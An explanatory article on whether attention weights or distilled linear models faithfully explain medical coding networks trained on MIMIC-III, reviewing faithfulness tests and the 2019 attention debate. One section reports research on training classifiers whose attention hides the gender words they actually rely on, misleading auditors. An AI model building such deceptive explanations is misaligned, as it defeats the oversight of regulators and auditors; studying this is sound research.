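# Attention weights and distilled linear models as explanations: faithfulness, accuracy and deployability

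## The task and the two kinds of explanation

Text classification assigns labels to documents, such as "spam" to an e-mail, a subject heading to an article, or a set of diagnosis codes to a hospital record. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which turn a text into long lists of numbers and combine them using millions of fitted parameters. Nobody can follow that arithmetic, so a person who has to act on the output usually wants a reason for it, most often the passage of the document that supports the label. Researchers call such a passage an evidence snippet or a rationale.

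There are two common ways to get such a snippet. The first uses the attention layer that many networks contain. This layer gives every position in the text a weight between 0 and 1, and the snippet is the stretch of text with the largest weights. The second leaves the network unchanged and trains a much simpler model to reproduce its outputs. The simple model adds up one fixed number per word, and the snippet comes from the words with the largest numbers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes models that people can inspect directly from explanations generated afterwards for an opaque model, and warns that such explanations can mislead. The second method fits both categories, because people can inspect the simple model directly but its purpose is to explain an opaque network.

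### Coding a hospital stay

Medical coding is a good task for comparing the two kinds of explanation, because researchers have tried both on the same medical coding network. When a patient leaves an American hospital, the attending doctor writes a discharge summary, and a clinical coder translates the record into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard catalogue of diagnoses and procedures. The codes are used in disease statistics and determine how much the hospital is paid for the stay. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025) describe this workflow in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* and note that authorities may treat some coding errors as fraud.

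Most of the experiments use MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers 38,597 adult patients and 49,785 adult admissions between 2001 and 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The records contain no names or true dates, and researchers must complete a course on protecting research participants and sign a data use agreement before they get access.

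The standard split of the data comes from *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CAML, an attention network for this task. The split has 47,724 discharge summaries for training and 1,632 for validation. The test set has 3,372 summaries according to that paper, and 3,373 according to *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2022). No patient appears in both the training and test data. The average training summary has 1,485 tokens (roughly, words) and 15.9 codes out of a possible 8,922. A model therefore makes 8,922 yes-or-no decisions about each document, about 16 of which should be yes.

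Those codes are very unevenly distributed. Gan and colleagues found that the 50 commonest account for 33.92% of all code assignments in MIMIC-III, yet every single admission has at least one code outside the 50. This matters for how one scores a model. Precision is the share of assigned codes that are correct, recall is the share of correct codes that the model assigns, and F1 combines them. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives,

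$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Micro F1 pools the counts over all codes before computing F1. Macro F1 averages over codes, so a code with three patients counts as much as one with three thousand. Suppose a model has 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives on a common code, and misses a rare code both times it applies. The F1 is 0.90 for the common code and 0 for the rare one, which gives a micro F1 of 0.89 and a macro F1 of 0.45. The gap is even wider with a full set of codes. Mullenbach and colleagues calculated that a system with perfect results on only the 500 most common codes would score 0.842 on micro F1 and 0.052 on macro F1.

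Macro F1 scores from different papers are not always comparable. Edin, Junge and colleagues found in *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* that earlier work had calculated macro F1 in a way that halved it. For a sense of current levels, Liu and Nguyen (2026) report in *Bridging the Version Gap* a micro F1 of 0.618 and a macro F1 of 0.333 on MIMIC-III, restricted to the roughly 3,700 codes that occur at least ten times.

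At these scores, a person still has a lot to check. Gan and colleagues point out that none of six published models got the complete set of codes right for more than 1.1% of admissions, whereas human coders did so for 54% in a small British study. The comparison is rough because the records were different. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) also concludes that expert review is still essential for checking both the codes and the evidence for them. A coder who receives 16 suggestions without supporting text has to search a document of well over a thousand words for each one, and that search is most of the work the software was meant to save.

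The MIMIC-III codes that serve as the answer key also have faults. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) notes that nobody had validated them a second time, and estimates that the most frequent ones are under-coded by up to 35%. They are also ICD-9 codes, which are no longer in active use. Some codes may have no support in the summary. In the newer MIMIC-IV database, the extraction procedure in *From Documents to Spans* (2026) found no supporting passage for 20.6% of code assignments. The procedure may have missed some passages, but a method that always returns a snippet will sometimes return one for a code that the summary doesn't support.

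### Attention weights

CAML shows the mechanism in its simplest form. The network first turns each position *n* of the document into a vector $h_n$, a list of numbers computed from a window of ten neighbouring words. For each code $\ell$ it also holds a learned vector $u_\ell$. The product of the two gives every position a score for that code, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The network then uses the weights to average the position vectors into one summary vector:

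$$\alpha_{\ell,n} = \frac{\exp(u_\ell \cdot h_n)}{\sum_m \exp(u_\ell \cdot h_m)}, \qquad v_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}\, h_n.$$

With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Finally, the model multiplies $v_\ell$ by another learned vector, $\beta_\ell$, adds a constant and converts the result to a probability.

The subscript $\ell$ indicates that each code has its own set of weights over the document, which is called label-wise attention. With one shared set, the network would highlight the same passage for pneumonia as for a broken hip. Later networks compute the position vectors and scores differently but keep the weighted average. Liu and Nguyen still count label-wise attention among the key components of high-performing coding models. To extract a snippet, Kim and colleagues find the four consecutive tokens with the highest average weight and add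 five tokens on each side.

Two features of the arithmetic make the weights harder to interpret than they look. A weight attaches to a position's vector, and that vector already mixes in the neighbouring words (in some networks, the whole document). The weight is also only half of what a position contributes. Written out, the quantity that decides the code is

$$\beta_\ell \cdot v_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}\,(\beta_\ell \cdot h_n),$$

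so a position with a large weight can raise the probability, lower it or hardly move it, depending on the second factor. The highlighted text shows only the first. Because the weights always sum to 1, there is also always a highest one, even in a document with no evidence for the code.

### Linear models and distillation

A bag-of-words linear model has no such hidden factor. It keeps one coefficient $w_{\ell,j}$ for each word *j* in the vocabulary and each code, and scores a document by adding up the coefficients of the words present:

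$$s_\ell = b_\ell + \sum_j w_{\ell,j}\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. (Some versions use the number of occurrences.) Each word's contribution is there to see, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. The price is that word order disappears. "Pneumonia" adds the same amount in "findings consistent with pneumonia" as in "no sign of pneumonia", and the coefficient for "no" is the same whatever the "no" refers to.

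Fitting a linear model to the true codes gives ordinary logistic regression. Distillation instead fits the linear model, called the student, to the predictions of a trained network, called the teacher. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022) applied distillation to medical coding in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*. They ran the teacher over the discharge summaries, saved its probability for every code, and fitted a separate linear regression per code to those probabilities on a logarithmic scale. They did not use the true codes to train the student.

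Kim and colleagues use the same scheme but first convert the teacher's probability *p* to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, because a linear score can be any number while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, and one of 0.9 becomes about 2.2. The student learns to match these values, and the inverse formula turns its scores back into probabilities. Both groups add an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero and leaves fewer words to inspect. They extract snippets much as with attention, by sliding a window along the document and keeping the stretch with the highest average coefficient.

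The student is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to a complex model's behaviour. It is global because it uses the same coefficients for every document. The popular method LIME instead builds local surrogates, fitting a new simple model around each document by altering its words and recording how the network's output changes.

Attention weights come from inside the accurate model, but they may not show what drove its output. A student's coefficients explain the student exactly, but the code on the coder's screen may have come from the teacher, which is a different model. Which explanation is better to show a coder depends on how far the attention weights can be trusted, how closely the student matches the teacher, and each option's accuracy and computing requirements.

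### Faithful, plausible, or merely alike

Much confusion in this literature comes from treating a convincing explanation as a true one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

Suppose a network assigns a pneumonia code to a summary only because the document begins with a heading that the respiratory ward uses. Any coder would accept the snippet "consolidation in the left lower lobe" as an explanation, but it would be unfaithful because the network did not rely on that text. Showing the heading would be faithful, though the coder would find it absurd. It would also be more useful in one respect, since it would reveal that the network will fail as soon as the ward changes its template. Jacovi and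 Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case when the stakes are high. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but false account of its basis. They also conclude that human ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation.

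A third property, fidelity, is the degree to which a student model's outputs match its teacher's. It is easy to mistake for faithfulness when the explanation is a distilled student. Wood-Doughty and colleagues call a student perfectly faithful if it and its teacher produce identical outputs on held-out documents. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption behind treating fidelity as faithfulness, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

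A student can match its teacher's outputs without explaining them. Suppose "metformin" and "diabetes" always occur together in a set of records. The teacher's output depends only on "diabetes", but the student's penalty happens to have left the whole coefficient on "metformin". The outputs agree on every record, so fidelity is perfect, yet the student's snippet points to a word that has no effect on the teacher. When the two outputs differ on a record, however, the student's coefficients cannot explain the teacher's output.

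### Testing evidence by deleting it

Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so researchers fall back on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem. The most widely used tests delete text and measure how the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave them their usual form in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets in which people have marked the supporting passages. Let $m(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted label on document *x*, and let *r* be the evidence. Then

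$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop when the evidence is removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the evidence remains, and lower is better. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, illustrate comprehensiveness with a film review that a model rates positive with probability 0.7. Without the highlighted words the probability is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave 0.6, sufficiency would be 0.1. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, while *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) keeps the original direction for the score itself. Studies of ICD coding sometimes measure the drop in a score for the whole set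 of codes. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, measure the loss of precision among the top-ranked codes.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree even when nothing is wrong with the explanation. If a discharge summary mentions pneumonia five times, any one mention could be enough to predict the code, so sufficiency is good. But deleting that mention leaves four others, so comprehensiveness is near zero.

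Deletion scores can also disagree with human judgement. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME on the same network, using ERASER's film reviews. Attention was more plausible, because it agreed better with the passages that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality), but it was less faithful by the deletion test, where LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

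Deletion scores are uncertain evidence of faithfulness. A document with its key phrases removed, or a snippet on its own, is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall simply because the input is strange. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a classifier in a second program that detects cut-up texts and changes the output only for those. This raised comprehensiveness for attention on the film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlighted words for intact reviews stayed the same.

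*Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest deletion scores a model can reach depend on its inner workings, so comparing raw scores across models can mislead. A linear student tested on its own outputs may do very well, but this would be little evidence that its snippets explain the teacher network. To test that, one has to delete the student's snippet and the attention snippet from the same document and run the teacher on what is left.

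## Attention weights as evidence in CAML and the tests that followed

CAML is small enough to trace from input to output. Mullenbach and colleagues first convert the text to lower case, drop tokens that contain no letters ("500" goes, "250mg" stays), replace words found in fewer than three training summaries with a placeholder, and cut documents off after 2,500 tokens. The model represents each remaining word as a vector of 100 numbers. These vectors start from word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words with similar surroundings, and training then adjusts them.

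Next comes the convolution. Fifty filters slide along the document, and at every position each filter multiplies the vectors of ten adjacent words by its own learned numbers, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The 50 results make up the position's vector $h_n$, which therefore describes a ten-word phrase. Label-wise attention then uses the code's vector $u_\ell$ to average the position vectors into $v_\ell$, and the network computes the code's probability from that average:

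$$\hat y_\ell = \sigma(\beta_\ell \cdot v_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Each code has only 101 parameters of its own, 50 in $u_\ell$, 50 in $\beta_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$, out of 6.14 million in the whole network. All codes share the filters and word vectors. Training adjusts all the parameters together to make the predicted probabilities match the codes that the hospital's coders assigned. The training data don't mark which passage supports a code, so the attention weights are learned only from their effect on prediction.

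CAML reached a micro F1 of 0.539 on the MIMIC-III test set, compared with 0.419 for a plain convolutional network and 0.272 for bag-of-words logistic regression. The plain convolutional network keeps only each filter's largest value over the whole document, so it uses the same summary vector for every code.

To explain a code, Mullenbach and colleagues take the four-token phrase with the largest attention weight and print it with five tokens on either side. They chose four because a human reader might mark a span of about that length. But CAML's filters cover ten tokens, so the weight applies to a longer stretch of text than the phrase.

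### One physician and 100 codes

Mullenbach and colleagues drew 100 predicted codes at random from the test set and showed a physician four snippets for each, without saying which method had selected each one. The physician saw the code and its description, picked every snippet that adequately explained the code's presence, and could mark some as highly informative.

Of the three rival methods, logistic regression took the phrase whose words had the largest total coefficient. The method for the plain convolutional network located where each filter reached its maximum and weighted those places by the filter's importance for the code. The third method used no trained classifier and picked the phrase with the highest cosine similarity to the code's official description, giving rare words more weight.

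| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative | Micro F1 of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 | 0.539 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 | no classifier |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 | 0.272 |
| Plain convolutional network | 36 | 13 | 0.419 |

These counts are the original evidence that attention gives good explanations in medical coding, but the evidence is weak. They come from one rater and 100 examples. If the ratings are treated as independent, the standard error of a difference between two methods is about 7 points, so CAML's lead of 5 over logistic regression could easily be chance. The counts also favor description matching somewhat, because Mullenbach and colleagues excluded cases in which no phrase resembled the description at all (about 12% of pairs in the test set).

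The more serious difficulty is what the physician was rating. A snippet counted as informative if it supported the code, whether or not the network had used it. Description matching did as well as CAML although it explains no prediction, and logistic regression came close with half of CAML's micro F1. For the code for systolic heart failure, the logistic regression snippet mentioned systolic dysfunction and the physician marked it highly informative. CAML's snippet for the same code described a leaking mitral valve and got no mark. The study measured plausibility, then, and on that measure a linear model was already competitive. (It had learned from the hospital's codes, so it was not a distilled student of CAML.)

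### What a weight contributes

The formula for CAML's score determines how much the highlighted phrase contributed to the prediction. Position *n* contributes $\alpha_n(\beta \cdot h_n)$ (omitting the subscript for the code), but the snippet rule uses only $\alpha_n$.

For example, a document scored for a pneumonia code might have just three positions, "ward", "consolidation" and "stable", with attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and $\beta \cdot h$ values of 0.1, 2 and 0. "Ward" then contributes 0.06 to the score and "consolidation" contributes 0.40, for a total of 0.46. The snippet would show "ward", although 87% of the score comes from "consolidation". If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, removing "ward" would raise the score to 1.0, while removing "consolidation" would cut it to 0.075.

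Training works against such mismatches. The derivative of the score with respect to the attention score of position *n* (the value before the softmax) is $\alpha_n(\beta \cdot h_n - \beta \cdot v)$. When a training summary has the code, each step therefore tends to move weight towards positions where $\beta \cdot h_n$ is above the current average, $\beta \cdot v$. This is probably why attention is so often high on sensible text. But the effect is weak where $\alpha_n$ is already small, it reverses on summaries without the code, and the model has few summaries from which to learn a rare code.

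One could display the product $\alpha_n(\beta \cdot h_n)$ instead of the weight, which would describe the network's last step exactly. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a related proposal by Kobayashi and colleagues, who consider the size of the vectors as well as the weights. Neither method accounts for how earlier steps mix information from different words. In CAML, a word affects the vectors of ten positions. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries a running summary, so every position's vector can contain information from every word. In such a network, the weight on "ward" may reflect information from "consolidation" several lines away.

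### The dispute of 2019

Most of the evidence on whether these problems matter in practice comes from work published in 2019, nearly all of it on recurrent networks, which are now less common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such networks on a range of tasks, two of which used MIMIC-III discharge summaries. One task was predicting whether a summary carried a diabetes code, and the other was predicting whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

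They compared attention weights with gradients (how fast the output changes as a word's input changes slightly) and leave-one-out scores (how much the output changes when the word is deleted). They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.47 for summaries without diabetes, 0.38 for those with it, and about 0.42 for anaemia. A τ of 0.4 means that the two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was only about 0.1.

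A discharge summary contains many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking lowers τ however good the explanation is. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Yet those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Agreement was also much higher (0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia) in a simple network that processed each word separately before the attention layer. This suggests that the mixing of words is the main cause of the low agreement.

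They then changed the weights while leaving the rest of the trained network alone. Shuffling the weights among the words 100 times often made little difference to the output, even when one word had a very large weight. Next, for each document, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. These weights often had almost no overlap with the originals. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network's output was 0.01 in both cases.

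The contribution formula shows how this can happen. If the recurrent network has spread the evidence over the whole text so that $\beta \cdot h_n$ is about the same at every position, the weighted average barely depends on the weights.

Diabetes was an exception. When a summary had the diabetes code, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate diabetes so precisely that the network has to put its weight on them. Many diagnosis codes have such telltale words, so attention may be more trustworthy for them than the paper's title implies. The exception did not hold for summaries without the code, understandably, since no particular passage shows that a patient does not have diabetes.

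Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on hospital notes, with tasks such as predicting readmission or death within a year. They also trained a bag-of-words logistic regression, converted the absolute values of its coefficients into weights with a softmax, and used these in place of the trained network's attention weights. AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, went from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission, from 0.83 to 0.80 for death and from 0.79 to 0.81 for complications after knee surgery. The largest loss, from 0.86 to 0.81, was in recognising 25 common conditions. The substituted weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, so two very different heat maps could accompany nearly equal performance. The logistic regression on its own was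 also about as accurate as the attention network on all five tasks. On thousands of ICD codes, by contrast, CAML had double the micro F1 of logistic regression.

#### Erasing the weights one by one

A more direct test is to remove what the network attends to and see whether its decision changes. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and reran only the final classification step. They left the text intact, so the network never had to process a document with words missing. They used Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics and reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp sorted by rating.

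In a network that attends to whole sentences, erasing the sentence with the largest weight usually had a larger effect than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the decision. Redundancy must be part of the reason, since any one of several sentences can show that a question is about sport. Serrano and Smith still found the result surprising, because these networks typically attended to ten sentences or fewer.

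They therefore kept erasing weights, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking the same positions by gradient tended to do better. In each of the 16 networks that mixed words before attention, documents where the gradient order changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In the networks that attended to single words, changing the decision often required erasing many of the small weights too, so the few highlighted words could not have been the whole reason for the decision.

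The results clearly depended on how much the network mixed words before applying attention. Decisions took longest to change in recurrent networks. They changed sooner in convolutional networks, where a vector depends only on nearby words, and sooner still in networks with no mixing, where attention was about as good a guide as gradients or better. CAML is convolutional, so the results are more favourable to it than to a recurrent network, though its ten-word filters are wider than the three-word and five-word ones in this study. Serrano and Smith did not test label-wise attention. Researchers have since run deletion tests on medical coding networks.

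#### The reply

Sarah Wiegreffe, who co-wrote the CAML paper, answered Jain and Wallace later in 2019 in *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019). She and Pinter accept the weak correlations with other measures but object to the swapped weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each document separately, so they never showed that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers *an* explanation, and that the existence of another does not make it false.

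Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One replaces the learned weights with equal weights for every position, to see whether the task needs attention. On two news datasets F1 fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped both from the rest of the study, since changing weights that a network hardly needs can't show whether those weights explain its predictions. Another test trains the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary. They varied a lot for summaries of patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for that group are weaker evidence against attention as an explanation.

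In the test that most favours attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the recurrent network's weights to a simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they would not help this model. In the last test, they trained an adversary, a second full network that has to reproduce the original network's outputs while keeping its attention weights as far as possible from the original ones. They then gave the adversary's weights to the simple model too. The table shows the resulting F1 scores.

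| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (IMDb) | Film sentences (SST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Recurrent network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Word-by-word model, own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Word-by-word model, recurrent network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
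| Word-by-word model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The recurrent network's attention weights improved the simple model's performance on every task, and by more than weights the simple model learned itself. The simple model performed poorly with the adversary's weights except on anaemia, where they differed less from the recurrent network's. So the recurrent network's weights contain information about which words matter for the task.

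This does not settle whether the weights show what the recurrent network itself relied on, because the simple model is a different model. On diabetes, one adversary also matched the original network's F1 (0.775) with clearly different attention. The divergence between the two sets of weights was 0.41, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Pushing the divergence to 0.65 brought F1 down to 0.690, and the table shows the weights of this more extreme and less accurate adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be moved around, but less freely than Jain and Wallace had made it look. They say their results should give pause to anyone who wants one faithful account of a prediction from attention, but they defend attention as a source of plausible explanations.

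The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that the same output is compatible with many attention heat maps, so a heat map can't establish that the network made its decision because of the highlighted words. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the learned weights are far from random. Serrano and Smith's results are the most relevant to a coder looking at a snippet, because they tested the network's learned weights against its own decisions. They found that attention was a noisy guide to which inputs mattered, and that gradients were often a better one.

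*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still cites this defence to support showing the most-attended sentences of a legal case, and then checks those sentences by removing them and seeing whether the predictions change. *Order in the Court* cites Bastings and Filippova, who question the need to debate whether attention is faithful when methods designed to measure a word's importance already exist.

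### Networks trained to hide what they use

The networks in these tests were trained without any attempt to make their attention weights misleading. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) asked whether someone could train a network to rely on certain words while putting its attention on others. They used short biographies of surgeons and other physicians, selected so that gender was a strong clue to the occupation. A recurrent network with ordinary attention was right 96.4% of the time and put half its attention on gender words such as "Ms." and "he". With those words anonymised, accuracy was 93.3%. A network trained to keep its attention off gender words put less than 0.1% of it on them but was also right 96.4% of the time, so it was very probably still using them.

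Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes in 66% of cases when the highlights came from ordinary attention, and in none when they came from the manipulated network. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The misleading highlights scored 2.67, not far below the 3.00 for the ordinary ones, because they still fell on reasonable words such as "medicine".

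The hidden information still affected predictions in the two ways that the contribution formula allows. In recurrent networks, it passed into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in a task of identifying gender from pronouns, a manipulated recurrent network still got over 99% of cases right. In a network that did not mix information between words, the vectors of the gender words grew larger instead, so these words still affected the prediction despite their tiny attention weights.

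On one sentiment task, the manipulation greatly reduced the accuracy of the smaller networks, but not that of BERT, a larger pretrained network. The study shows that attention weights cannot prove to a regulator or an auditor that a classifier ignores some part of its input, though it does not show that ordinary training hides what a classifier uses. This matters in medical coding because the codes determine payment, so whoever trains the network may have an interest in which codes it favours and in making its reasons look innocent.

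### Explanations as hints for a student

The best results for attention come from a different kind of test. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) treats an explanation as a teaching aid. A teacher network labels a set of documents, and student networks learn to predict those labels. Some students also see which words the explanation method picked out in each training document. If the method reveals something about the teacher, these students should predict its labels on new documents more accurately than students trained without the explanations.

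The students get no hints on the new documents. This is essential because a worthless method could otherwise win by highlighting the opening words whenever the teacher's answer is "positive" and the words after them whenever it is "negative". The student would then infer the answer from the position of the highlight.

The teacher was a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the hints were the 10% of words that each method ranked highest. With 2,000 training reviews, a BERT student matched the teacher's label on 92.6% of new reviews without hints and on 95.2% with hints from attention. Hints from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave 93.6%, and hints from LIME gave 92.6%, the same as no hints.

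These students used the hints to adjust their own attention, which could have given attention an unfair advantage. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained other students to predict the highlighted words as a second task. Attention remained the best method for the BERT students. A recurrent student with no attention layer also improved, from 71.1% to 78.1% with 4,000 reviews. Randomly chosen words raised it to 75.8%, however, so most of the gain did not depend on which words were highlighted.

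The same study also ranked the methods by deletion, which gave a different order. LIME, one of the weakest teaching aids, came first on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Attention came second on comprehensiveness and third on sufficiency. Across all students, the teaching and deletion rankings agreed moderately (τ = 0.39). People did not benefit from the hints either. Thirty crowdworkers studied reviews with explanations and then guessed the teacher model's answers on new reviews. They were right 69% of the time after seeing attention, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

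*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger gains in translation. Each explanation is a grid showing how much each source word matters for each translated word. The researchers used eight methods to compute these grids from a trained translation network, then inserted them into the attention layers of a new student network. They scored the student's output by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Attention and two other methods produced the largest gains, which reached 20.0 points for German to English, 28.8 for French and 27.9 for Arabic.

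The student had unusual help in achieving improvements of 20 to 30 BLEU points, which would be exceptionally large in ordinary translation. It received the grids during testing as well as training, and the main experiments computed them from the reference translation, so the grids contained information about the sentence the student had to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to rank the methods. The ranking depended on the teacher. With a larger multilingual teacher, attention fell behind Value Zeroing, which blanks out one word's content inside the network and measures the effect. With that teacher, attention hints made the student worse for German in three of the four ways of inserting them.

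Even a clear win in such a test would not show that an explanation is faithful. Suppose again that "metformin" and "diabetes" always occur together and the teacher uses only "diabetes". A hint that highlights "metformin" would teach a student to predict the teacher perfectly, even though the teacher never used that word. A hint helps if it marks words that are informative about the answer and does so in a form the student can easily learn from. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found evidence that ease of learning matters. They trained a separate network to reproduce each method's grids, and the methods whose strongest entries it reproduced best were also the ones that helped students most. Attention grids were the easiest to reproduce. Some of attention's success as a teaching aid may therefore come from how easily one network can learn the patterns another produces.

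### Attention in language models

Modern language models have many layers of attention, each with several sets of weights called heads, so there are more steps between a weight and the output. Two experiments from 2026 compared attention with behaviour in such models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word, which language models sometimes break. In the group of cases where most failures occurred, attention to the instruction was nearly the same in failures and successes. The average weight on "do not" was 0.006 in both, and the weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal that does not directly indicate which information the model uses.

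*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted one of five kinds of message into a model's context and measured both the attention on the message and the model's subsequent behaviour. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. The only kind that had an effect ranked third in attention, and another with almost the same amount of attention had no effect. Attention instead tracked how surprising the wording was. The sample was small, with 36 matched cases.

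Both experiments averaged the attention weights over heads, which may hide the effect of a single important head. Some newer methods learn how to combine heads instead. The experiments also provide little evidence about CAML, where one attention layer feeds the decision directly and each code has its own weights.

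## Linear students of three medical coding networks

What attention weights can show depends on the network's design. A distilled student needs only the documents and the network's outputs, so it can supply evidence for a network's predictions even when the attention is unsuitable or the owner keeps the parameters secret. Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried this with three published ICD coding networks as teachers, and measured how closely each student matched its teacher, how accurate it was and how good its snippets looked.

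### Fitting a student to log-probabilities

For each code $\ell$, Wood-Doughty and colleagues looked for the coefficients that minimise (up to constant factors)

$$\sum_i \left(\log p_{i,\ell} - b_\ell - w_\ell \cdot x_i\right)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_{\ell,j}|,$$

where $p_{i,\ell}$ is the teacher's probability for the code on summary *i* and $x_i$ records the words in the summary. The first term is the squared gap between the student's score and the logarithm of the teacher's probability. The second is the L1 penalty, with α set to 0.0001 for one teacher and 0.01 for the other two. With only the teacher's outputs to learn from, the student copies the teacher's mistakes along with everything else.

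With the logarithm, mistaking a probability of 0.0001 for 0.001 is penalized as much as mistaking 0.05 for 0.5, because both are off by a factor of ten. The teacher gives nearly all of the 8,922 codes a tiny probability on any one summary, so most of the fitting goes into differences among probabilities that all mean the code is unlikely to apply. The logarithm also lets the student predict probabilities above 1, which the log-odds used by Kim and colleagues rule out.

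### The three teachers

DR-CAML adds to CAML a second small network that turns each code's official description into a vector, and a training penalty that pulls the code's $\beta_\ell$ towards that vector. This lets the model use what it learns from codes with similar descriptions when a code has few patients. Mullenbach and colleagues found that this raised micro F1 on the 50 most frequent codes from 0.614 to 0.633 but slightly lowered it on the full set, from 0.539 to 0.529. Wood-Doughty and colleagues could reproduce DR-CAML's published scores but not CAML's, because the released CAML parameters gave a micro F1 of only 0.298.

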